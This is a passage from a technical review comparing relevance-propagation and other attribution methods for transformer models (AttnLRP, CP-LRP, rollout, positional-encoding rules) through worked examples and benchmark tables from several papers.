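| 12 | AttnLRP | 2.50 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 12 | Fall when another word replaces it | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

An explanation that holds attention weights constant correctly attributes the content to "Lane", but it misses the repetition that led the model to select "Lane". AttnLRP recovers some of the repetition's effect at a match logit of 4 and almost none at 12.

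The AI company Anthropic made the same choice as Ali and colleagues in its attribution graphs, which trace a prediction through features (internal directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept). *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) holds the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their computed values, so the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The paper acknowledges that the graphs do not explain why heads attend where they do, and that this can leave out the most interesting part of a computation. In induction, for example, the graph can show a strong connection from "Lane" to the prediction without showing why the model copied that word rather than another.

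### Passing relevance through the softmax

To explain the weights, AttnLRP needs a rule for the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues derive one from a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual logits. The derivative of weight $a_j$ with respect to logit $z_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial z_i} = a_j(\delta_{ij} - a_i)$$

The expansion writes each weight as a linear part plus a constant:

$$a_j = a_j\Big(z_j - \sum_i a_i z_i\Big) + \tilde b_j$$

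Logit $i$ receives the fraction of $R(a_j)$ that its own term makes up in $a_j$, which is $z_i(\delta_{ij} - a_i)$. Summing over all the weights gives the softmax rule:

$$R(z_i) = z_i\Big(R(a_i) - a_i\sum_j R(a_j)\Big)$$

The constant $\tilde b_j$ acts as a bias and receives the remaining relevance, which is not propagated further. For logits (2, 0) and relevance (1, 0) on the two weights, the first logit receives $2 \times (1 - 0.881) = 0.238$. The second logit receives zero because its value is zero. The bias receives the other 0.762.

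Achtibat and colleagues defend the bias by pointing out that softmax has a nonzero output even when every logit is zero. With $N$ tokens, each weight is then $1/N$, which can't be attributed to any input. This is a good reason to include a bias, but it doesn't determine the bias's size. The constant in the expansion is the intercept of the tangent at the actual logits, which in the example is 0.671 for the first weight, rather than the 0.5 that softmax outputs for two zero logits.

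You and colleagues describe the AttnLRP rules as conserving relevance locally, which is true only if the bias counts as a recipient. Achtibat and colleagues explicitly count it as one, following Bach and colleagues in treating a bias as an extra neuron, so they regard the relevance it absorbs as preserved rather than lost. But the scores of the real inputs no longer sum to the output.

The bias can also be negative, and the logits then receive more relevance than the weights did. Suppose one token has a logit of 5 and 99 others have a logit of 0. The first token's weight is 0.60. If all the relevance is on that weight, its logit receives $5 \times 0.40 = 2.0$ times that relevance, and the bias receives −1.0 times that relevance.

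### Alternatives to a bias that absorbs relevance

Earlier LRP methods enforced conservation at the softmax. Voita, Sennrich and Titov split the bias's share of the relevance equally among the logits. Chefer and colleagues used the identity rule, which passes each weight's relevance to the corresponding logit, and Achtibat and colleagues assume that Ding and colleagues did the same.

Both approaches can assign relevance to a logit of zero, so the next rule down has to divide by zero. In the example with logits (2, 0), equal distribution would assign a relevance of 0.381 to the second logit, which is zero.

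Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated the problem by giving a model a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest and asking how high climbers got in 1922. They then explained one token of its correct answer. AttnLRP and constant weights gave relevance scores between −4 and 4, while both conserving rules gave scores as large as $10^{15}$ in either direction, so their heatmaps looked like random noise. AttnLRP gave the highest score to the correct token in the article. With constant weights, much of the relevance went to the marker at the start of the text and to unrelated words such as "attracts". This comparison rests on one prompt, and the model may use more of the text than the answer itself, as they acknowledge.

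A third option is to drop the bias and divide by the linear part alone, but this can reverse the signs of scores. At logits (2, 0), the second weight is 0.119, but its linear part is −0.210. If all the relevance is on that weight, dividing by the linear part gives the first logit a score of +1. The rule with a bias gives it −1.76. The negative sign is correct because raising the first logit lowers the second weight.

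The absorbing bias therefore avoids both failures, but it makes heads lose relevance. After the equal split, applying the softmax rule to the weights' half leaves

$$\tfrac12 R(y) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Cov}_a(z,v)\cdot g$$

for the values, queries and keys together. In the first example this is half of 0.881 plus half of 0.210, or 0.545. When attention is concentrated on one token, the covariance vanishes and the head passes down only half of its relevance. The skip connection beside it passes down everything it receives. A path through three such heads therefore keeps an eighth of its relevance, although each head simply copies one token's content. Constant weights would keep all of it.

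### Adding a constant to every logit

The softmax output depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to both logits leaves the output unchanged, because the factor $e^{10}$ cancels in the division. The softmax rule, however, multiplies by the logits themselves. The following scores are calculated from the formula, not taken from a published experiment. In every row, the weights are 0.881 and 0.119 and their relevance is (1, 0).

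| Logits | Score of the first | Score of the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2) | 0 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| (2, 0) | 0.238 | 0 | 0.238 |
| (12, 10) | 1.43 | −1.19 | 0.238 |

The scores have the same total in each row because adding $c$ to every logit changes the score of logit $i$ by $c\,(R(a_i) - a_i\sum_j R(a_j))$, and these changes sum to zero. But subtracting 2 moves all the relevance from the first logit to the second, and adding 10 makes the second look like strong evidence against the output. A larger constant could make both scores arbitrarily large in magnitude.

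The source of the shift determines whether this arbitrariness affects the token scores. Adding a bias vector to every key shifts all of a query's logits equally. On the key side, the extra relevance is assigned to the bias and is not passed on to the tokens. On the query side, the additions of 1.19 and −1.19 go to the same query and cancel. Two models that differ only in their key biases therefore receive the same token scores. The shift changes only the scores of internal units, so it does not violate implementation invariance for the tokens.

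If the shift comes instead from a component that all the token vectors share, it does affect the tokens' relevance scores. The equal split sends half of each logit's relevance to its key, so the first token gains 0.60 and the second loses 0.60. The shared component cannot influence where the head attends, yet it makes one token appear to support the output and the other to oppose it. These scores also add noise to any map that sums many heads.

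### Flat and concentrated attention

You et al. raise two objections to propagating relevance through the softmax. One is that when the logits are uniform, the head attends equally to every token by default, without any evidence from the input. They write that LRP then spreads relevance evenly, whereas leave-one-out scores would be close to zero if all the features were close to zero.

The objection fits the older method of dividing the bias's share equally among the logits, not the softmax rule itself. With all logits at zero, every term in the softmax rule is zero and the bias absorbs the weights' whole share, which is why Achtibat and colleagues included it. In AttnLRP, the default instead means that the weights take half the relevance away from the values and pass none of it on.

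You et al. also object that linearising softmax introduces error. When the logits are large but similar, attention is nearly uniform, yet removing one input can have a large effect that the local derivative fails to predict. With logits of (10, 10) and values of 1 and 0, for example, the head outputs 0.5. Setting the first logit to zero lowers the output to almost 0, and setting the second to zero raises it to almost 1, so the true effects are about 0.5 and −0.5. AttnLRP assigns the logits 1.25 and −1.25, which have the right signs but are about 2.5 times too large. You et al. expect the derivative to carry little information in such cases, but with two tokens softmax is steepest when the weights are equal.

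The opposite error occurs when one token receives nearly all the attention. Achtibat and colleagues note that as a weight approaches 1, the derivative of softmax vanishes and the bias captures all the relevance. They regard this as harmless inside attention because relevance still reaches the values, as it does when the weights are constant. The problem is more serious for a standalone softmax, such as the one that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. For that case, they suggest flattening the output by raising the temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. In their experiments, they removed the final softmax and explained the logits.

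However, the values do not carry the information that a saturated head leaves out. In the "Harbour Lane" example, raising the match logit from 4 to 12 makes where the head attends depend more on the match, since losing the match now lowers the output by 4.50 rather than 3.79. Yet AttnLRP's score for each "Harbour" falls from 0.61 to 0.001. The rule therefore explains unsaturated heads better than saturated ones. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because its path passes through the region where the softmax is still steep. If only the match logit rises from 0 to 12 along the path, its score is exactly 4.50.

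This weakens the case against constant weights in models whose heads attend sharply. For these heads, AttnLRP also attributes almost nothing to queries and keys, and it loses half of each head's relevance. The choice matters more for heads with more even attention, because AttnLRP can assign relevance to a matching token that constant weights would miss.

For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues offer a version of AttnLRP that applies the positive-products rule to the linearised softmax, which makes the explanations more accurate but takes longer to compute. When speed matters, they recommend holding the attention weights constant and using AttnLRP's rules for the rest of the model, which also removes a source of noisy gradients. They found little difference in accuracy for standard vision models.

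### Relevance carried by position

Attention on its own ignores word order. Shuffling the tokens doesn't change the logit that a head without position information computes for each pair of tokens. Transformers therefore need a positional encoding, which adds information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier LRP methods for transformers leave this information out of the explanation.

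Each input is a pair consisting of a token's embedding and a set of positional vectors, rather than the embedding alone. The set has a separate vector for each layer in which position enters, which prevents a positional effect in one layer from hiding an effect in another.

Some models add a position vector $P_i$ to the token's embedding $E_i$ before the first block. The vector can be learned, or it can consist of sines and cosines of the position, as in the original transformer. Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance of the sum with the epsilon rule, one coordinate at a time:

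$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}\,R(P_i + E_i)$$

If a coordinate of the embedding is 0.3, the matching coordinate of the position vector is 0.1, and their sum has a relevance of 2, the embedding receives 1.5 and the position vector 0.5. When the position vector is computed from sines and cosines, the rule treats its values as if the model had looked them up in a table, so relevance doesn't have to pass through the trigonometric functions.

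Bakish and colleagues prove that methods violate conservation if they keep only the embedding's share and leave out the position's. Ali and colleagues tested conservation using the sum of the embedding and position vectors as the input, so their totals already included the position's contribution. However, they could not show how much of a token's score came from its position.

Many recent models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, use rotary positional encoding instead. In each layer, the model divides every query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a given query and key, the inner product after rotation depends only on the distance between the two tokens. For example, if the query and the key are both (1, 0), their inner product is 1 without rotation and 0.5 when their angles differ by 60 degrees. Moving both tokens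 ten places along the text doesn't change the inner product.

Position now enters only through the queries and keys, so a method that holds the attention weights constant gives it no relevance. A head that always attends to the previous word shows the problem. The distance between tokens determines everything about where the head looks, but the explanation would credit only the copied word. Bakish and colleagues therefore build on AttnLRP. Once relevance reaches the rotated query $\tilde Q_i$ and the rotated key $\tilde K_i$, they apply the equal split between the rotation matrix $M_i$ and the vector it multiplies:

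$$R(M_i) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde Q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde K_i)$$

They prove that their rules satisfy conservation for this kind of encoding and that earlier rules can give inaccurate explanations in simplified tasks that depend on position. The method uses AttnLRP to propagate relevance through the softmax, so it has the same problem with saturated heads. When a head attends to the previous word with a weight close to 1, almost no relevance reaches the rotations.

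The equal split is also less natural here than in a product of two computed quantities. The rotation for the tenth position is the same for every text, much like a learned weight, and LRP gives learned weights no relevance. Moving a word to another position does change its rotation, which is a reason to treat the rotation as an input. But the equal split compares the rotation with a matrix of zeros, whereas having no rotation means an angle of zero, which leaves a token's query and key unchanged. Even at that angle, the rule assigns half of their relevance to position.

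Bakish and colleagues produce the final map by adding up the positive scores over all coordinates and layers and discarding the negative ones. A token whose embedding has scores of 3 and −2 in two coordinates contributes 3 instead of 1. The rules conserve relevance until this step, but the scores in the final map do not sum to the output. The map also can't show that a word's position counted against the prediction. When a word appears to matter, one would need separate relevance scores for its embedding and position to tell whether the model responded to the word itself or to its place in the sentence.

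### Explaining attention logits by pairs of features

One can keep the attention weights fixed when tracing content and explain the attention logits separately. Another Anthropic paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), does this to fill the gap in the attribution graphs. The method relies on each logit being bilinear in the vectors at the query and key positions.

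Suppose the vector at the query position is a sum of features $\sum_m \alpha_m f_m$ and the vector at the key position is a sum $\sum_n \beta_n h_n$, where $\alpha_m$ and $\beta_n$ say how active each feature is. If one fixes the normalisation divisors and leaves out biases and rotations, the logit is

$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{m,n}\alpha_m\,\beta_n\; f_m W_Q W_K^\top h_n^\top$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the terms add up exactly to the logit. This decomposition doesn't require a rule for dividing a product between its factors or passing relevance through the softmax. In the "Harbour Lane" example, the important pair is a query-side feature for the current word being "Harbour" and a key-side feature for the previous word having been "Harbour". Scoring the pair shows the match between the two words, which is more informative than scoring each word separately.

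Saturation also doesn't affect the pair scores, because they describe the logit rather than the weight. If the match raises the logit by 12, its pair receives 12, however close the weight is to 1. The scores don't measure how much the match changed the output, which also depends on the other logits and on the values.

Shifts in the logits are still a problem, but they are easy to handle. Suppose the logit for "Lane" is 12, of which 4 comes from the match and 8 from a pair of features that are active at every position. The logit for an unrelated word is 8, all from that second pair. The largest term at "Lane" therefore doesn't explain why "Lane" gets more weight than the other word. Subtracting the unrelated word's terms from those of "Lane" leaves only the 4 from the match, which makes the weight on "Lane" $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight on the other word. An explanation of why a head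 attended to one token is most useful when it compares that token with a specific alternative.

With 100 active features at each position, a single logit has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, and a head computes one logit for every position it can attend to. Features also rarely reconstruct the model's internal vectors perfectly, so some terms involve an unexplained remainder. As with the pairwise scores for gated neurons, the method works only if a few terms account for most of the total.

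The features in a pair also need explaining. The key-side feature in the induction example exists because an earlier head attended to the previous position and copied "Harbour" from it. Holding that head's attention weights fixed lets us explain where the feature's content came from, but explaining why the head attended to the previous position takes another set of pairs, in which the relevant features or rotations represent position.

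## How the methods compare when tested

Small worked examples show where the rules disagree, but only experiments on whole models can show how much the disagreements matter once thousands of neurons and heads combine. Before 2025, the main comparisons came from researchers testing their own methods against older ones. You et al. tested two existing LRP variants without proposing a new one, and their results complicate the earlier rankings.

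### Early tests on images

Chefer and colleagues tested their method on ViT-Base, which reads an image as patches of 16 × 16 pixels. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, they masked pixels in both orders and measured the area under each accuracy curve. They also compared the maps with the outlines of objects in 4,276 labelled images. In the table, the gap is the difference between the two areas under the curves, and the overlap is the area that a map and an outline share, as a percentage of the area they cover together.

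| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Gap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 | 61.95 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 | 55.42 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.85 | 57.94 |
| Last layer's attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 | 46.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 | 32.89 |

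LRP propagates relevance back to the pixels using the rule for ReLU networks, while partial LRP stops at the last attention map and uses its relevance. Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks, here weights the last attention map by its gradient.

The old LRP rules, applied to a transformer without modification, had a gap of only 1.55. A random ranking would have a gap of about zero, because reading a random list forwards or backwards makes no difference, so LRP ranked the pixels barely better than chance. Stopping at the last attention map avoided most of this problem.

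LRP also gave nearly the same map for every class. When Chefer and colleagues explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, their own method's area improved from 17.03 to 16.04. LRP's area changed from 41.94 to 41.93, and partial LRP's stayed at 19.64.

These results don't reveal which repair was responsible, because the ablations vary only how the method builds the final map:

| Version | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Overlap |
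|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Attention weights in place of their gradients | 18.23 | 52.88 | 59.88 |
| Last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 59.93 |
| One block near the input only | 27.33 | 37.42 | 39.06 |

The version that uses only the last block still beats partial LRP, Grad-CAM and raw attention, which use the same block. Chefer and colleagues conclude that most of their advantage comes from combining relevance with gradients rather than from multiplying matrices across blocks. But the version without gradients does about as well as the last-block version. Either step alone gives more than half of the improvement over partial LRP in the first column, so their benefits largely overlap.

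### Separating attention from normalisation

Ali and colleagues ran a cleaner ablation, starting from Gradient × Input and holding constant the attention weights (the AH-rule), the normalisation divisors (the LN-rule), or both (CP-LRP).

Their nine datasets included film reviews, tweets, dialogue, molecules and handwritten digits. For text, they started with a sentence containing only unknown-word markers and restored the real tokens, most relevant first. A good explanation should raise the probability of the correct class quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. For molecules and digits, they added the parts of a graph instead. The last column shows the plain average over all nine datasets.

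| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 reviews | Tweet emotions | Digits | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.324 | 0.535 |
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.554 | 0.358 | 0.569 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.426 | 0.658 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.942 | 0.728 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.942 | 0.737 |
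| Divisors constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.947 | 0.777 |
| Both constant (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.948 | 0.783 |

Gradient-weighted rollout is the simpler method from later in 2021, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

Fixing the divisors in layer normalisation raised the average score by 0.049, and fixing the attention weights as well added only 0.006. About nine-tenths of the total improvement therefore came from fixing the divisors, although layer normalisation was not among the three obstacles named in 2021. Fixing only the attention weights raised the average by 0.009 but slightly lowered the scores on IMDB and on the molecules.

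A second test supports the same conclusion. Ali and colleagues removed inputs in order of increasing absolute relevance and measured how far the output drifted from its original value. The LN-rule reduced this drift on all nine datasets. The AH-rule reduced it on six and increased it on three. Using both rules together gave the lowest drift on every dataset. Rollout did worse than a random order on the digits, with an error of 115 compared with 70 for the random order.

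It is uncertain how far these results carry over to current models. The models for digits and molecules had only two layers, and the sentiment model for SST-2 had an accuracy of 81.3%. In deeper models, relevance passes through more attention heads and normalisations, which could change the relative benefit of the two repairs.

A method can fail to conserve the total and still put the inputs in nearly the right order. On the digits, Gradient × Input failed the conservation check badly, but its ranking scored 0.942, against 0.948 for CP-LRP.

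### Larger language models and the gamma rule

Achtibat and colleagues extended the comparison to language models with billions of parameters. They measured the gap between the two perturbation curves, so a higher score is better and zero is chance level.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2-7b, IMDB | Llama 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
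| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | not tested | not tested |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model many times with different parts of the input removed. The task was to classify a review on IMDB and to predict the next word on Wikipedia.

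The table shows that changing CP-LRP from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule raised its score on the vision model from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP, which also uses the gamma rule for images, scored 6.19. About 96% of the difference between the original CP-LRP and AttnLRP therefore came from damping opposing contributions, and at most the remaining 0.13 points came from the different treatment of attention. Comparing AttnLRP only with the original CP-LRP would have made it seem that explaining the attention weights had more than doubled the score.

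On Llama 2, AttnLRP scored 39% higher than CP-LRP on Wikipedia and 45% higher on IMDB. Neither method used the gamma rule there, so the rule can't explain the lead. But the methods differ in more than their treatment of attention. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP's advantage grows with the number of non-linear operations, and they give gated feed-forward layers as an example. Llama models have such layers, which may account for part of the lead.

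Rollout scored −3.49 on Wikipedia, much worse than chance. Removing the tokens it ranked lowest hurt the prediction more than removing those it ranked highest, probably because attention often goes to tokens with little content. In tests on BERT, Chefer and colleagues found that rollout focused mostly on the separator token.

Gradient-weighted rollout, by contrast, beat the original CP-LRP on Wikipedia and slightly outperformed it on images. It ranked tokens well despite its crude treatment of skip connections.

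Achtibat and colleagues left the original method of Chefer and colleagues out of their tests because it was numerically unstable in preliminary experiments. The GradSkip experiments on ViT-Base included both groups' methods, and their insertion–deletion scores were equal, so a large lead in one laboratory's test does not guarantee a lead in another's.

### Testing the scores of internal neurons

AttnLRP also scores units inside the model, and Achtibat and colleagues checked some of these scores by intervening. They gave Phi-1.5, a small language model, the start of a sentence about where the ice bear lives, and it continued with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, responds most strongly to texts about cold. For a sentence about children and sugar, a similar search found a neuron in layer 18 whose output makes words for sweets more likely.

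They then switched off the first neuron and strongly amplified the second, and the model's output placed ice bears in a candy store. Amplifying a third neuron, associated with dryness and sand, led to "desert" instead.

These edits show that the selected neurons can steer the output, but they are weaker evidence that AttnLRP found the neurons that mattered most for the original answer. The candy-store edit changed two neurons at once, and strongly amplifying a neuron can push a model towards a topic even if that neuron didn't contribute to the original prediction. A comparative test would switch off the top neurons chosen by each of several methods and measure how much each set lowers the probability of "Arctic".

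### Leave-one-out scores against perturbation curves

You et al. compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP on 12-layer BERT-base models trained to classify the film reviews in SST and IMDB. They measured the correlation between each method's scores and the leave-one-out scores, which they computed by hiding one token at a time from the attention mechanism. They also measured the gap between the two perturbation curves.

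| Scores | SST correlation | SST gap | IMDB correlation | IMDB gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP matched the leave-one-out scores much better, but AttnLRP had a slightly larger gap between the two removal curves. AttnLRP was better at finding the tokens that mattered most. Removing its top tokens first lowered the output to an average of 0.05, compared with 0.22 for CP-LRP. When the bottom tokens were removed first, the average was 1.00 for CP-LRP and 0.88 for AttnLRP, so CP-LRP was better at finding the tokens that mattered least.

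On IMDB, CP-LRP scores best on both measures, though it leads by only 0.01 in correlation. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features, which would make the improvement smaller. They also say CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP in insertion and deletion tests, but their IMDB result contradicts this.

The IMDB gap also conflicts with the Llama 2 result, where AttnLRP won on the same dataset with a similar measure. The choice of model may explain the difference, because BERT has ordinary feed-forward layers instead of gated ones, so it has fewer of the non-linear operations that AttnLRP handles better than CP-LRP. The tests also differed in how they removed text. On IMDB, You and colleagues removed 16 neighbouring tokens at a time to save computation.

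A method's ranking on one model often does not hold on another. In the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, for instance, ALTI-Logit led on GPT-2 but not on Llama 3.

### Where in the model the choice matters

To find out which layers caused the difference, You and colleagues started from AttnLRP and held the attention weights constant in only some of the twelve layers. Layer 1 is closest to the input.

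| Layers with constant attention weights | SST correlation | SST gap | IMDB correlation | IMDB gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| 1–12 (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

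On SST, holding the weights constant in only the upper six layers gives a correlation of 0.55, higher than when they are held constant in every layer. The lower six layers account for little of the improvement. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule causes the most error in the middle and later layers.

The IMDB results support only part of this conclusion. The highest correlation, 0.30, came from holding the weights constant in the first seven, eight or nine layers. Holding them constant in only the last two layers made the explanation worse by correlation, which fell from 0.25 to 0.20, but better by the perturbation gap, which rose from 6.36 to 6.67.

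The gap on SST is also sensitive to small changes. It is 0.98 when the weights are constant in every layer except the first, and 0.79 when they are constant in every layer. But making them constant in only the first layer raises AttnLRP's gap from 0.83 to 0.87. Because changing a single layer can shift the gap this much, AttnLRP's lead of 0.04 over CP-LRP is very weak evidence that it is the better method. You et al. give no margins of error for these figures.

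The ablation also doesn't isolate the softmax rule, because holding the weights constant in a layer also removes the equal split of relevance between weights and values, which can halve the relevance that a head passes down. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the equal split and changing only what happens to the weights' half.

### Why the measures disagree

Conservation, correlation and perturbation tests respond to different properties of the same scores. Conservation depends only on their sum. A perturbation curve depends only on their order, so scores of 10, 1 and 0 produce the same curve as 3, 2 and 1. A correlation depends on their relative sizes, and one very large score can dominate it.

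Interactions between tokens can make correlation and perturbation tests produce opposite results even when both work correctly. Suppose a review contains "great", "superb" and "fun". "Great" and "superb" add 1 to the positive score, whether one or both are present, and "fun" adds another 0.3, so the total is 1.3. The leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.3, because removing one of the two strong words leaves the other. A method that splits the credit between them would assign 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3.

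Removing the words in the order each list recommends gives the following outputs:

| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fun", "great", "superb" (leave-one-out) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| "great", "superb", "fun" (shared credit) | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.53 |

Shared credit lowers the output faster on average. Reversing each order swaps the two averages, so the gap is +0.13 for shared credit and −0.13 for the leave-one-out scores. The correlation between the two lists is exactly −1, so shared credit gets the worst possible result when judged against leave-one-out scores, even though it does better on the perturbation test.

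The IMDB results fit this pattern. Leave-one-out scores correlate perfectly with themselves, but their gap was only 3.14, less than half that of either LRP variant. Long reviews usually express the same opinion several times, so hiding one word changes little. Removing text in chunks may add to the difference, since the leave-one-out scores came from single tokens.

Critics have long objected that perturbation tests use unnatural inputs. This problem also affects the two measures differently. A long review with one word hidden still resembles texts the model has seen, but the inputs used for a perturbation curve soon become badly damaged. Achtibat and colleagues use the gap between the curves to reduce this problem. Subtracting one curve from the other cancels the effect of the damage if it lowers the output equally in both.

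The cancellation is incomplete if the damage depends on which part of the input one removes. Suppose a vision model reacts more strongly to a hole in the middle of an image than to a missing border. A map that always highlighted the middle would then score well, even if the model had based its decision on the background. In that case, one can't use the gap to distinguish such a map from a correct explanation.

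Test results also depend on how input tokens are removed. Ali and colleagues replaced them with unknown-word markers, whereas You and colleagues hid them with the attention mask. An unknown-word marker still occupies a position and receives attention, while masking a token redistributes its attention among the remaining tokens. Scores that are perfectly faithful for one kind of removal could therefore do poorly under the other.

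Tests also differ in how they rank negative scores. If "not" has a score of −3 and "film" a score of 0.1, a test that removes the highest-ranked tokens first will remove "not" last if it ranks by signed score, but first if it ranks by absolute size. Ali and colleagues used signed scores when adding tokens, because adding those with the strongest support should raise the model's output for the predicted class. They used absolute scores when removing tokens, because removing unimportant ones should leave the output unchanged.

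### Agreement with human annotations

Some tests compare the explanation with the evidence a person considers correct, instead of removing parts of the input. Achtibat and colleagues used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short texts in which annotators marked the answer. They considered only questions that the model answered correctly. Top-1 is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring token lay inside the marked answer. Overlap compares the marked answer with all the tokens that have positive relevance.

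| Method | Mixtral 8x7b, top-1 | Mixtral 8x7b, overlap | Flan-T5-XL, top-1 | Flan-T5-XL, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| AtMan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| CP-LRP | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
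| AttnLRP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

AtMan suppresses tokens inside the attention layers and measures how the output changes.

CP-LRP performs almost as well as AttnLRP on Flan-T5-XL but much worse on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that uses a softmax to weight the outputs of several feed-forward networks. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the gap on Mixtral to these expert layers and to the gates in the feed-forward networks. This supports the view that AttnLRP's advantage depends on the operations in a model, and that the advantage is small when standard attention is its only source.

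AtMan and Grad-CAM do well here, where the task is to find one short answer in a text. Both scored below chance on IMDB with Llama 2 (−0.20 and −0.82), where the model has to weigh evidence spread over a whole review. Integrated gradients guarantees completeness, but its score still dropped from 0.68 on Mixtral to 0.10 on Flan-T5-XL, where even Gradient × Input reached 0.60.

Such tests can mislead because the model may not use the evidence a person would mark. A model must also read the question to find an answer, but the overlap score penalises any relevance assigned to the question. Achtibat and colleagues admit that the assumption behind the test is not entirely accurate and use the test only to identify a trend. The outlines in the ImageNet test have the same problem, since a model can recognise a dog from its head alone.

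Comparing explanations with human annotations can reward the wrong behaviour. Chefer and colleagues compared explanations of a BERT classifier with passages that people had marked in film reviews, and their own method did best. But they note that partial LRP benefits from a flaw. It highlights both positive and negative words, whichever class it is explaining, and this happens to match annotators who mark whole sentences. BERT's tokenizer splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and in the maps from their own method the two pieces supported opposite classes. That may be an accurate account of the classifier, but no annotator would mark the word that way.

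### Computational cost

LRP needs a fixed number of passes through the model regardless of input length, while methods that perturb tokens one by one need one forward pass per token. For LRP on large models, Achtibat and colleagues recommend gradient checkpointing, which stores the activations of only some layers and recomputes the rest when needed. An explanation then takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

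| | Computation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with checkpointing | constant | grows with the square root of the number of layers |
| Perturbing one token at a time | grows with the number of tokens | constant |

By a common rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. LRP would then take about as much as four forward passes, and perturbation would take about 250 times as much as LRP for a text of 1,000 tokens. Perturbation would also have to repeat the work to score the units inside each layer, whereas LRP produces those scores as it works backward through the layers.

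The difference is smaller for short texts. On SST-2, Ali and colleagues measured 0.024 seconds for a prediction, 0.012 for CP-LRP, 0.016 for gradient-weighted rollout and 0.0004 for plain rollout. The explanation times must exclude the prediction, since rollout uses attention weights from a forward pass. Leave-one-out scores for a 20-token sentence would require 20 additional predictions, or about half a second if run in sequence. Running them in parallel would be faster but would not reduce the computation.

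Long texts make some comparisons impractical. Achtibat and colleagues ran KernelSHAP only on images because it required too much computation on large language models, and Ali and colleagues left attention flow out of most of their tests for the same reason. There is therefore less evidence about how the more computationally demanding methods perform on large models.

More computation does not reliably produce a better explanation. KernelSHAP needs more computation than CP-LRP with the gamma rule but scored lower on ViT-B-16 (4.71 versus 6.06). In the GradSkip experiments, however, the masking method MUTEX clearly beat AttnLRP while using about 15 times as many operations.

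The time for a single explanation also excludes the computation needed to choose settings. Achtibat and colleagues searched for good settings for AtMan, SmoothGrad and the rollout methods on part of the data, and their own gamma rule needs tuning too. If researchers choose $\gamma$ with a perturbation test, they have to run many extra forward passes before the first explanation, and any biases in that test affect the value they choose.
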